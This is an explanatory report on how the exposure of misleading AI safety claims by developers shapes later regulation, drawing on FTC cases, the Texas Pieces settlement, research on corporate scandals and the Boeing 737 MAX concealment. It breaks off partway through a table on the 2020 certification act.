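# How exposure of misleading safety claims by AI developers affects subsequent regulatory action

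## What counts as a misleading safety claim, and what regulators can do about one

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make many claims about its safety. They publish error rates, describe the tests a model has passed, promise precautions for the next one and tell parents that a chatbot suits their children. Some of these claims have turned out to be false, unsupported by evidence or missing an important fact. Journalists, former employees, courts, regulators and occasionally the companies themselves have exposed these problems. Government responses have varied widely. Texas settled with a medical AI firm in 2024 without a fine, while California suspended a driverless-car operator's permit. Much of AI law relies on what developers report about their own products, so it matters in practice whether exposure causes governments to act, how soon they act and how long any new rules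 last.

### Claims, exposures and accidents

A safety claim is a statement by a developer that a product is safe, that it has passed tests, or that the developer will handle it under stated precautions. Such a claim can mislead in four ways:

- A false statement: a company says that AI screens every message in a children's app, and no such system is running.
- A claim without support: a firm advertises an error rate for its medical software but has never measured it properly.
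- A material omission: after a collision in October 2023 the driverless-car company Cruise suggested that its vehicle had stopped on impact, and did not disclose that it had dragged the pedestrian, as Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) recount in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*.
- A broken promise: a laboratory pledges a safety report with every new model, then releases a model without one.

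False statements, unsupported claims and broken promises differ in what an outsider has to prove. To show that a statement is false, the outsider must establish how the product behaves, which for an AI system can take months of testing. An unsupported claim is easier to challenge, because the outsider only has to show that the company's files contain no adequate test. A broken promise is easier still to prove, but often no law required the company to keep it.

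Exposure is the moment when outsiders learn of the gap between the claim and the facts. Exposure and accidents can each happen without the other. A regulator may find an advertised error rate implausible before any patient comes to harm, and a driverless car may injure someone even though its operator has described its limits honestly. In the Cruise case, the collision and the concealment came so close together that it takes some work to tell which of them prompted California to act. Every case of this kind requires asking whether the government responded to the misleading claim or to the injury.

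### The range of official responses

Regulatory action means any official response, and the responses vary in stringency, that is, in how much they bind: whether the measure is mandatory, what it requires, who checks, and what a breach costs. In rough order, from the weakest to the strictest:

1. Inquiry. An agency demands documents or testimony. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, questioned companies that offer companion chatbots under a power that lets it compel answers without alleging a violation.
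2. Voluntary commitment. A company promises in public to do something that no law obliges it to do.
3. Enforcement under existing law. An agency or a state's attorney general applies a general statute to one company, and the case ends in a fine, a settlement or an order.
4. Disclosure duty. A new rule makes developers publish or report something. New York's RAISE Act, effective from January 2027, will give developers of the most capable models 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. By Pao and colleagues' comparison, California allows 15 days.
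5. Binding standard. The law fixes what the product must do or which tests it must pass.
6. Ban or licence. The state forbids the product, or allows it only under a permit that it can withdraw.

This ordering is only rough. An enforcement order can forbid one firm to sell one product, which for that firm is a ban. A voluntary commitment can also gain legal force, since the law on deception may apply if a company advertises its pledge to customers and then breaks it. An inquiry changes nothing by itself but may produce the evidence for any later action.

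The lag is the time from exposure to a given regulatory action, so each action in a case has its own lag. For example, in the summer of 2026 the FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, according to a CBS News report cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The investigation became public on 30 September. Two weeks later the agency sent each company a demand for documents more than 50 pages long, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Any lawsuit, penalty or rule would come later still. Governments will therefore seem quicker to an observer who records only the first inquiry than to one who waits for a statute. A full record also needs the date when a measure is weakened or repealed, since a rule that lasts a year is a different outcome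 from one that stays.

### How deception law works

For most of the history of commercial AI, American regulators had little to use against a developer's misleading safety claims except laws that never mention AI. The main federal one is section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC (1983) set out a three-step test for deception in a policy statement addressed to a congressional committee.

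First, the seller must have said, left out or done something that would probably mislead buyers. A claim may be express or implied, and the agency does not have to show that it actually misled anyone. An omission counts when the missing information was needed to keep the rest from misleading, but a seller need not disclose every fact a buyer would find useful. The statement lists failure to perform promised services as an example of a deceptive practice, so the test also covers some broken promises.

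Second, the agency considers how a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would understand the claim. It looks at the whole advertisement, and accurate fine print may not be enough to correct a false headline. If a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. If the seller targets a particular group, such as children or doctors, the agency considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand the claim. A seller is not liable just because a few people misunderstand a claim, for example by believing that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The agency also generally doesn't act against puffery, meaning exaggeration so obvious that ordinary buyers discount it, but the FTC once refused to excuse the claim that a television antenna was an "electronic miracle".

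Third, the claim must be material, which means likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, as are claims or omissions that significantly involve health or safety, so materiality is rarely hard to establish for safety claims. Because the FTC also treats a finding of materiality as a finding that injury is likely, it can bring a case over an exposed claim without waiting for an accident.

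Vague safety claims are hard to challenge as deceptive. Pao and colleagues, who are lawyers advising companies, observe that courts often treat general statements about safety or responsible governance as puffery. When investors sued General Motors and Cruise under securities law, the court held that "fully driverless" could not support a claim, because it told investors only that no safety driver sat in the car. The court held that "Level 4 autonomy" could support one, because it is a defined engineering grade. The lawyers advise companies to prefer plain, nontechnical wording in public, since it is harder to measure against a definition. This is sensible advice for clients, but the result is bad for everyone else, because developers face less legal risk under the law on deception when they say less that anyone could check.

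The test also concerns what sellers tell buyers, so it applies poorly to assurances given to a legislature or a minister. This is one reason California's later ban on false statements about catastrophic risk from AI is relevant.

State attorneys general enforce their own states' versions of the statute. Texas's version allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review. In October 2026 attorneys general sued OpenAI under such laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reported that the attorneys general want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to do so, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it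 gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

### Operation AI Comply

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Its chair at the time, Lina Khan, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Three of the cases concerned schemes that sold online shops with promises of AI-driven income. According to the agency, consumers lost at least $25 million in one of them and more than $15.9 million in another. These schemes were an old kind of fraud marketed as AI, and they had little to do with safety.

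The case against DoNotPay is more instructive. The company sold what it called a robot lawyer and, according to the complaint, had never tested whether the chatbot's output matched a human lawyer's. It agreed to pay $193,000, to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits, and to stop claiming without evidence that the service could replace a professional. The payment is trivial, but the last condition is useful because it makes the company responsible for having evidence. The same condition would fit a developer who says that a model has passed its safety tests. An earlier case, which the FTC cited as a forerunner, involved a claim closer to safety. NGL Labs allegedly claimed that AI moderated an anonymous messaging app that it marketed to children.

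The FTC continued to police AI claims after the change of president in January 2025. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen new FTC cases in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities, many of them involving claims made to other businesses. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized its orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which will pay a total of $930,000 over allegations that they falsely claimed to offer an AI "Active Listening" marketing service.

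### The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies

Texas provides the clearer example of a safety claim. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading output from an AI model. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement*, 2024). The announcement does not mention any injured patients.

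Under the agreement, Pieces must explain what its accuracy figures mean and how it calculates them whenever it uses them in marketing. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that the company may instead have a third party substantiate the figures. Pieces must also tell customers about known harmful uses and make no unsubstantiated claims about accuracy, and the state will monitor its compliance periodically until 2029 (Rangel 2024, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*). The agreement imposed no financial penalty, and the company may ask to rescind it after a year.

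Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told Healthcare Dive that its error rate was accurate, that the order does not mention the safety of its products, and that the industry has no common standard for classifying hallucinations in clinical summaries. The last point has some merit, but the lack of a standard also weakens Pieces's own figure, because a rate of one in 100,000 depends on what the company decides to call severe, and a hospital has no means of checking it. Texas did not have to prove its view in court because the parties settled. The case shows that a doubtful safety figure can lead to a binding regulatory response without an accident, and that the response may be mild.

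### The reversal of the Rytr order

The fifth case in Operation AI Comply ended differently, with the FTC setting aside its own order. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could, among other things, produce customer reviews, and some subscribers generated tens of thousands of them. The FTC alleged that the company was giving others the means to deceive, and it voted three to two to approve a settlement that barred Rytr from selling any review-writing service. The order became final on 16 December 2024. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported that the agency set it aside on 22 December 2025, when Andrew Ferguson, one of the two dissenters, was chairman.

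The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives a legal reason and a political one for setting aside the order against Rytr. The legal reason is that the tool had legitimate uses, and the original complaint never alleged that anyone had published the false reviews or that Rytr knew of unlawful use. The political reason is the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told the agency to review its past orders and to modify or drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the decision as the FTC's first to carry out the plan.

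In the new order, the agency says it will continue to pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and it gives DoNotPay as an example. The case against Rytr did not rest on lies about its product, so setting aside that order is not a retreat from policing misleading claims. The reversal does show how easily an enforcement order can be undone. A commission with two sitting members reversed this one about a year after their predecessors had made it final, with the company's consent and without going to court or needing a new statute.

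The test for deception that supports a case against a false safety claim could also be used against state AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC proposed to treat steering a model's outputs towards undisclosed aims as potentially deceptive, even when a developer does it to comply with a state's AI law. The FTC suggested that federal law might pre-empt such state laws, meaning that states could no longer enforce them, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog of the law firm Covington.

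### The problem of attribution

A rule that follows a scandal may already have been planned. According to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), Texas announced a large enforcement drive on privacy and AI in June 2024, three months before it published the Pieces settlement. The state may have acted because of the company's claim, or it may have been looking for a suitable case. The state also exposed the claim itself, in the same press release that announced its response, so the lag between the two means very little.

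It is also hard to tell what prompted the FTC's 2026 investigation. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported it on 30 September amid scrutiny of AI security incidents that the public had not known about. If the agency opened the investigation in the summer, the September disclosures cannot have started it, even though the headlines make it look like a reaction within days. The disclosures may well have hastened the October demands for documents. Repeals are no easier to attribute. Ferguson had set out his legal objections to the Rytr order in September 2024, ten months before the AI Action Plan existed, and his promotion might have been enough to end the order without the plan.

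Some kinds of evidence help show whether an exposure led to a rule. A draft that predates the exposure is evidence that the exposure did not cause the rule to exist, though it may still have made the rule stricter or brought it forward. A clause that closes exactly the gap the exposure revealed, or a legislative record that cites the episode, is evidence that the exposure contributed. If a neighbouring state with no scandal of its own passes the same rule in the same months, a common cause becomes more likely. Statistical studies of corporate scandals compare many firms and years, but a single case offers only dates and documents, and officials have reasons to present a long-planned measure as a swift response.

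## What research on corporate scandals shows about later regulation

Research on accounting fraud provides the longest record of how governments respond when outsiders learn that companies have misled them. *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2017) covers 2,244 corporate scandals and 1,081 regulations from 26 countries between 1800 and 2015. It finds that new rules become somewhat more likely after scandals, and that scandals also become more likely after new rules. Company accounts pose a similar problem to AI developers' safety claims, because in both cases the company reports on itself to people who cannot easily check.

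### Two centuries of scandals and rules

The researchers searched newspaper archives in each country, read the historical literature and asked local experts to look for gaps. In Portugal, where much of the press has no searchable archive, they skimmed Friday editions at the National Library in Lisbon. They counted an event as an accounting scandal only if it met four conditions: it involved financial reporting, the practice was legally or morally wrong by local standards, outsiders suffered (for instance from a fall in the share price), and there was a public outcry. Of the 2,244 scandals, 888 met all four conditions. Most of the others were cases such as bribery or insider trading, in which the accounts played a smaller part or none.

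The team dated each scandal to the year the press first discussed it, which may be long after the misconduct. They dated each regulation to the year it was enacted.

They then ran a Granger causality test, a standard way to check whether one series of events helps to predict another. For each country and year, R equals 1 if the country enacted at least one regulation and 0 if it enacted none. S records scandals in the same way. The equation for regulation is:

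logit P(R = 1) = α + β·(average of S over the previous three years) + γ·(average of R over the previous three years) + controls

The logit function converts a probability into a number that a linear equation can model. If β is positive, regulation tends to follow scandals. The γ term accounts for regulation that tends to follow earlier regulation, for instance because legislators keep amending it. The controls cover income per head, inflation and lasting differences between countries. A second equation predicts scandals from the same two averages.

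The table compares a country that had an event in each of the previous three years with one that had none.

| Event in each of the previous three years | Chance of a new regulation | Chance of a new scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Scandal | rises from 16% to 22% | rises from 16% to 52% |
| Regulation | rises from 15% to 31% | rises from 21% to 35% |

Three consecutive years of scandal raise the chance of a new rule by only six percentage points. Earlier regulation predicts new regulation better than scandal does.

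The link between scandals and later regulation is also fragile. In their strictest model, the researchers controlled for each calendar year to remove anything that affected all countries at once. The link is then statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the researchers treat it as absent in the paper's introduction. When they counted only accounting scandals and accounting rules, they found the link only in the model with the fewest controls. The link appears in the full data for 1946 to 2015 but not in the years from 1970 onwards. Scandals were so common in those later years that recording only whether a year had one leaves little to compare. Britain, for example, had only six years without one. The link also holds for emerging markets but not for developed ones. The evidence that scandals lead to regulation in a rich country today is therefore much weaker than the main result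 suggests.

### Why scandals follow new rules

The link from regulation to later scandals is more consistent, appearing in every version of the main model. Hail and colleagues offer several explanations. Governments may fail to enforce the rules. Companies may shift their misconduct to areas the rules do not cover. Before its bankruptcy in 2008, for example, the bank Lehman Brothers booked short-term borrowing as sales to look less indebted, and its auditor confirmed that this conformed to the accounting standards. New rules may also backfire by prompting conduct that nobody foresaw.

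A more favourable explanation is that a rule defines an offence and gives officials the means to find it. Many American companies treated bribes to foreign officials as a cost of doing business until the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act made such bribes illegal in 1977. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought eight cases under the Act within ten years and more than 50 within twenty, but the rise in cases does not mean that bribery increased.

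The researchers cannot separate these explanations with their data, yet they conclude that the results cast doubt on the effectiveness of regulation. That goes too far, because the number of known scandals does not measure how much misconduct occurred. Likewise, if a law requires AI developers to report incidents, the number of known failures will probably rise at first even if developers become more careful.

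A Granger test also cannot prove that scandals cause regulation, since a third event may cause both. A market crash, for example, exposes hidden frauds and puts legislators under pressure to act at the same time. The researchers controlled for financial crises, but only with a yes-or-no measure. Dating rules by enactment also doesn't show whether a scandal prompted them, since some may have been in draft before it broke.

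The data have other gaps that matter for AI policy. The study does not measure how strict regulations are, since it counts a minor change in disclosure and a major statute as one regulation each. It found only 12 clear cases of deregulation and excluded them from the main analysis, so the results reveal little about how long rules last. And because the study defines scandals as involving public outcry, the data omit exposures that caused none and cannot be used to calculate how often an exposed falsehood leads to a rule.

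### How news of a scandal changes opinion

Experiments can establish cause and effect more firmly, though only for one step, the effect of news coverage on public opinion. In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee (2024) surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. About 17,500 of them took part in the first experiment, in 2020. Some read an article about a real scandal at a large bank in their country, such as Wells Fargo in the United States, while a control group read about the ordinary business of a non-bank company. The scandal article came in five versions. One gave only the facts, two added comments from either a left-wing or a right-wing party, one described cosy relations between banks and regulators, and one focused on a victim.

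Participants then rated six statements about financial regulation, which the researchers combined into a scale from 1 to 5. All five versions increased support for regulation, by between 0.10 and 0.13 points, or 13% to 17% of a standard deviation. An article that praised a bank and its chief executive had no significant effect. The scandal articles had a significant effect in Australia, France, Germany and the United States, but not in Switzerland or the United Kingdom. A later round with different scandals reproduced the overall result.

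Technology companies are a closer comparison to AI developers. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, studied reactions to the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained private data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. They surveyed 3,986 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in March 2023. Ten days later they invited the same people to a second survey, in which each person read either an article about the affair or a neutral business story.

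The article raised support for regulating technology companies in all four countries, by between 0.10 points on a five-point scale in the United Kingdom and 0.32 points in the United States. The researchers had predicted no effect in the United States, the home of the largest technology companies. The article had a larger effect on how personally important people considered the issue, raising it by an average of 0.44 points. People also said they were more likely to sign a petition, contact a representative or take other political action, although this effect was not significant in France or the United Kingdom.

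Among people who read the article, support for regulation rose about as much among centrists and conservatives as among progressives. Between the two surveys, the share who strongly supported it rose from 36% to 50% among centrists and conservatives and from 53% to 63% among progressives. These figures only compare readers before and after they read the article, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison with the control group.

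Anger rose by 1.58 points, far more than any other response. Culpepper and colleagues estimate that it accounts for more than 99% of the effect on opinions. The estimate assumes that nothing else influenced both anger and opinions, which is hard to accept because the article also gave readers new information. The researchers did rule out the possibility that scandals only affect people who are already angry. The effect on support for regulation was larger among people who started with little anger towards technology companies (0.32 points) than among those who started with a lot (0.13).

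Both experiments have limits as evidence about misleading safety claims. The researchers measured opinions immediately after people read an article they might never have chosen to read, whereas a bill can take months or years to pass. The Facebook article also mentioned that the company had escaped legal liability, which may itself have angered readers. And neither team compared a company that lied with one that caused the same harm without lying, so the experiments cannot show whether people were reacting to the deception or to the harm.

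### From public anger to law

A change in opinion matters only if politicians respond to it. In their 2026 book *Billionaire Backlash*, Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue that scandals can make politicians respond. *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann, 2026), an interview with Culpepper and Lee, summarises their view that scandals can often mobilise the public against the power of big business, and that this kind of populism can be useful.

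The argument rests on latent opinion, meaning views that people hold but rarely act on. Most voters pay little attention to technical subjects such as bank capital or data protection. Lobbyists do, and they usually get their way because politicians expect no penalty for siding with them. A scandal gives the public a simple story with a villain. Voters begin to care, politicians start to worry about the next election, and companies gain less from their access to officials.

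Two American laws illustrate the argument. House Republicans opposed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on corporate governance until a few weeks before Congress passed it in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In 2010 Republican senators were blocking the Dodd–Frank Act, a broad reform of finance, but gave way after congressional hearings exposed conflicts of interest at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Culpepper and Lee argue in *The Art of the Shitty Deal* that the hearings gave journalists a clear story and made the bank and its chief executive the face of the whole industry.

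In Australia, a series of bank scandals led the government to appoint a Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, in 2017. Culpepper and Lee surveyed Australians the next year for *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal* and found no significant relationship between which party people supported and their views on financial regulation. This fits the claim that a corporate scandal can unite voters who disagree about most other things.

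The Facebook case is less convincing. Culpepper and colleagues point to California's privacy law and the European Union's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act as signs that governments began to confront large technology companies after Cambridge Analytica. But the Digital Markets Act is chiefly a competition law and is only loosely connected to a leak of personal data.

The argument also has limits, especially in the United States. The researchers acknowledge that a corporate scandal involving a politically active chief executive may divide voters along party lines. They also note that the heads of the largest technology companies were prominent at President Trump's inauguration in 2025. If voters see a developer as an ally of one party, evidence that it misled the public may anger only the other party's supporters. The researchers' list of governments that acted after the Cambridge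 Analytica scandal includes California and the European Union, but not the US Congress.

### Laws made in a crisis

Even if scandals lead to laws, the laws may be bad. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) that Congress had acted in an atmosphere of emergency and imposed requirements that the available research did not support. For example, the Act stops accounting firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit, although most of the studies she reviewed had found that such services did not make audits worse. In her account, advocates already had these proposals and used the crisis to get them passed.

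Romano later extended the criticism to financial regulation in general. Culpepper and colleagues describe her view as an "iron law" that American financial regulation follows scandals and crises, and that legislators pass it quickly and with too little information. She also thought that such laws are hard to repeal, and proposed that they lapse or be reviewed after a fixed number of years.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, agrees that reform follows crises but draws almost the opposite conclusion, that the period after a crisis is often the only chance to pass a serious law. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) he described a "regulatory sine curve", in which regulation tightens after a scandal and loosens as public attention fades. He argued that this happens because investors are numerous and scattered and organise only when they are angry, while the industry is always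 organised. Once the anger has passed, companies can seek exemptions, challenge rules in court and press for smaller enforcement budgets. An expiry date for the law would help them, since they would only have to wait until the public lost interest.

Robert Prentice and David Spence replied to Romano in 2007 that a fuller review of the research supported much of Sarbanes–Oxley. Her argument is also in some tension with itself. If advocates had prepared their proposals long before the scandal, people had already had time to examine them, and the law was less improvised than its quick passage suggests. She is still right that an old proposal may not address the problem the scandal revealed.

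The historical data do not settle the dispute. Hail and colleagues found only 12 clear cases of deregulation in two centuries, which seems to support Romano's view that rules are hard to remove. But the loosening that Coffee describes mostly happens without a formal repeal, so a count of enacted rules would miss it. Whether a rule has lasted depends on its enforcement as well as its text.

### Exposure without a regulator

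Exposure can also change what companies do without any new law. In 2019 the Guardian reported that contractors for Apple were listening to confidential recordings from its voice assistant, Siri. Apple apologised and began to review recordings only from users who had opted in. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to work out when this kind of pressure would be enough to keep AI products safe.

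The model has two groups of players, developers and users. A developer earns a benefit *b* whenever a user adopts its product, and pays an extra cost *c* if it makes the product safe. A user gains from a safe product and loses more from an unsafe one. Users may adopt everything, adopt nothing, or follow one of two news outlets. The careful outlet charges a fee and judges developers correctly with probability *q*. The careless one is free, but its judgments are no more accurate than chance. Over time, players copy whichever strategies earn more than the average.

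Suppose that every user follows the careful outlet. A safe developer then earns *qb* − *c*, while an unsafe developer earns (1 − *q*)*b*, because the outlet sometimes approves an unsafe product by mistake. Safety is therefore the more profitable choice when:

(2*q* − 1)*b* > *c*

In one of the paper's examples, *b* is 0.4, *c* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.9. The left side is then 0.32, so developers do better to act safely. If the outlet's accuracy fell to 70%, the left side would be 0.16 and developers would do better to cut corners.

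Users also need a reason to pay for the information. Using the same example's figures for users' gains, losses and fee, paying for the careful outlet is their best option only when between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. Below that range, users do better to refuse every product, and above it, to trust every developer and save the fee. This produces a cycle in which good reporting makes most products safe, users stop paying for it, unsafe developers take advantage of them, and the reporting becomes valuable again.

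The cycle does not always start. Of more than a million starting points tested, 38.6% led to a state in which developers made only unsafe products and users refused to adopt any. Simulations escaped that state when some players occasionally changed strategy at random. Safe conduct also broke down when reporting was too inaccurate, or when the fee or the cost of safety was too high.

An earlier model, in *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), added regulators and let commentators decide whether to investigate. In the model, commentators gain reputation from a correct verdict and lose it from a wrong one. Suppose that a correct verdict gains a commentator 5, a wrong one loses 1, and a commentator who does no research is wrong half the time. If all users are listening, research improves the commentator's expected result by 3, half the difference between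 gaining 5 and losing 1. Investigation is therefore worthwhile if the resources it takes are valued at 0.5, the paper's low figure, but not if they are valued at 5, its high one. Balabanova and colleagues recommend that developers and regulators be more open because openness reduces the resources needed to investigate.

The results also depended on whom the commentators investigated. When they reported accurately on developers, users could avoid unsafe products and regulators had little reason to spend money on enforcement. When they reported on regulators instead, enforcement remained necessary. Everyone could then end up behaving well if regulators gained more from public adoption of AI than they spent on enforcement, and if the penalty for unsafe development exceeded the cost of safety.

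Both models leave out voters and legislators, so they can show exposure replacing regulation but not leading to it. They also assume that the people at risk are customers who can refuse the product. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car had no such choice, and Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover harm to society at large. An accuracy of 90% is also a generous assumption, because a journalist may have no access to the AI model or the company's tests. Reporting alone is most likely to work for faults that ordinary users can see and avoid.

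### What an official should learn from one failed claim

A simple calculation shows how much a single exposure should change an official's view of a developer. The figures are illustrative and do not come from any real company. Suppose an official thinks that a developer is 80% likely to be candid and 20% likely to be self-serving. Safety claims by candid firms fail 5% of the time, through honest error, and those by self-serving firms fail 40% of the time. The official checks one claim and it fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the developer is candid is now:

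(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.40) = 0.04 / 0.12 ≈ 33%

One failed claim cut the official's confidence from 80% to 33%. A successful check would have raised it only to about 86%, because self-serving firms' claims also hold up 60% of the time. After the failure, the developer would need to pass five checks in a row to bring the official's confidence back above 80%.

The chance that the developer's next claim will fail has risen from 12% to about 28%. Before the failure, a $1 million check was worth doing only if relying on a false claim would cost more than about $8.3 million. Now it is worth doing if relying on one would cost more than about $3.5 million.

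The calculation gives officials another reason to check a developer's next claim rather than trust it. There is still a one-in-three chance that the developer is candid and made an honest mistake, so an official who keeps trusting it will probably be wrong, but one who treats it as a liar could easily be wrong too. By checking the claim, the official can find out whether it is true without first deciding whether the developer is honest.

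The result also depends on how the official learned of the failure. Suppose the developer made 20 claims that fail independently, and a journalist who checked them all reported only that at least one was false. A candid firm would have at least one failure in 20 about 64% of the time, so the official's confidence that the firm is candid should fall only from 80% to about 72%. Newspapers rarely report the claims that turned out to be true, whereas an official who checks a random sample knows how many claims passed and how many failed.

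## Boeing and the 737 MAX: a full cycle from concealment to law to partial retreat

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had left the software involved in both crashes out of the pilots' manual and withheld important facts about it from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that approves aircraft designs. The case is a useful starting point for AI because Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification, and AI developers similarly test their own models. Enough time has passed to follow the government's response through a new law in 2020, a partial retreat in 2022 and the end of the criminal case in 2025.

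### What Boeing told the FAA and what it left out

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

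This happened on both flights. It had also happened to the Lion Air aircraft the day before its crash, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. They landed safely but did not record the remedy in the maintenance log. The next day's crew had no record of the remedy, and their manual did not describe MCAS.

Much of the evidence about Boeing's conduct comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they collected about 600,000 pages of records. Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the staff relied heavily on Boeing's internal documents,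 which show the following:

- In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents, but the staff found no evidence that it told the FAA, airlines or pilots.
- In June 2013 employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Their minutes warned that presenting it as new might have "a greater certification and training impact".
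- In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.
- In August 2017 Boeing learned that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. It kept delivering them, and a year later it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked.

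Boeing had a strong financial reason to play down MCAS. Under a 2011 contract, it would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

The manual's description of the broken alert was false. The other episodes were mostly omissions, and some broke no rule. Boeing said it had no duty to share the ten-second result, and the committee's staff agreed.

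### Delegated certification

The FAA lets manufacturers certify parts of their own designs under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. A unit of the manufacturer's own employees checks on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the rules. The FAA relies on these employees to report problems, but the company pays them.

At Boeing this often failed. At least four of these employees knew about the ten-second result, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. One agreed to the 2013 plan to play down MCAS. Another raised concerns in 2016 about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of which contributed to the crashes. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and the employee did not report them to the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey that year, 39% of the unit members who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

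A law of 5 October 2018 directed the FAA to streamline certification and make full use of its power to delegate (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The Lion Air aircraft crashed 24 days later. Congress therefore reversed its own recent policy when it tightened the rules in 2020, which makes it unlikely that it was already moving toward the new law before the crashes.

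### How the concealment came to light

Boeing told airlines about MCAS in November 2018, about two weeks after the Lion Air crash, and pilots protested that they had not known the system existed. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a stabiliser that moves by itself, but it let the aircraft keep flying. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. Congressional hearings, whistleblowers and Boeing's internal records revealed the rest over the next 18 months.

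| Official action | Date | Time since the second crash |
|---|---|---|
| FAA grounds the MAX | 13 March 2019 | 3 days |
| FAA approves its return to service | November 2020 | 20 months |
| Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act becomes law | 27 December 2020 | 21 months |
| Boeing enters a deferred prosecution agreement | 7 January 2021 | 22 months |
| Congress drops the cockpit-alert deadline | 29 December 2022 | 45 months |
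| FAA ends consultation on draft disclosure guidance | 25 August 2023 | 53 months |

The lags look different from the first crash: 135 days to the grounding and almost 26 months to the law.

Boeing entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but later drop it if the company meets their terms. The U.S. Department of Justice charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted to the conspiracy, including concealing changes to MCAS from the FAA group that assessed pilot training, according to a summary by the law firm Constantine Cannon (2021).

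Newspapers reported a settlement of $2.5 billion. AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) reports that $1.77 billion of this was compensation for airlines and $500 million was for the families of the dead. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total and no more than the Southwest discount might have cost. Prosecutors also charged one person, a former chief technical pilot, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

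### What the 2020 act requires

Congress passed the act before Boeing's admission but after the House committee's staff had published their findings. Several provisions correspond closely to those findings. The table pairs each of these provisions with the related finding, drawing on the U.S. Code and Elias.

| What Boeing did | What the act requires |
|---|---|
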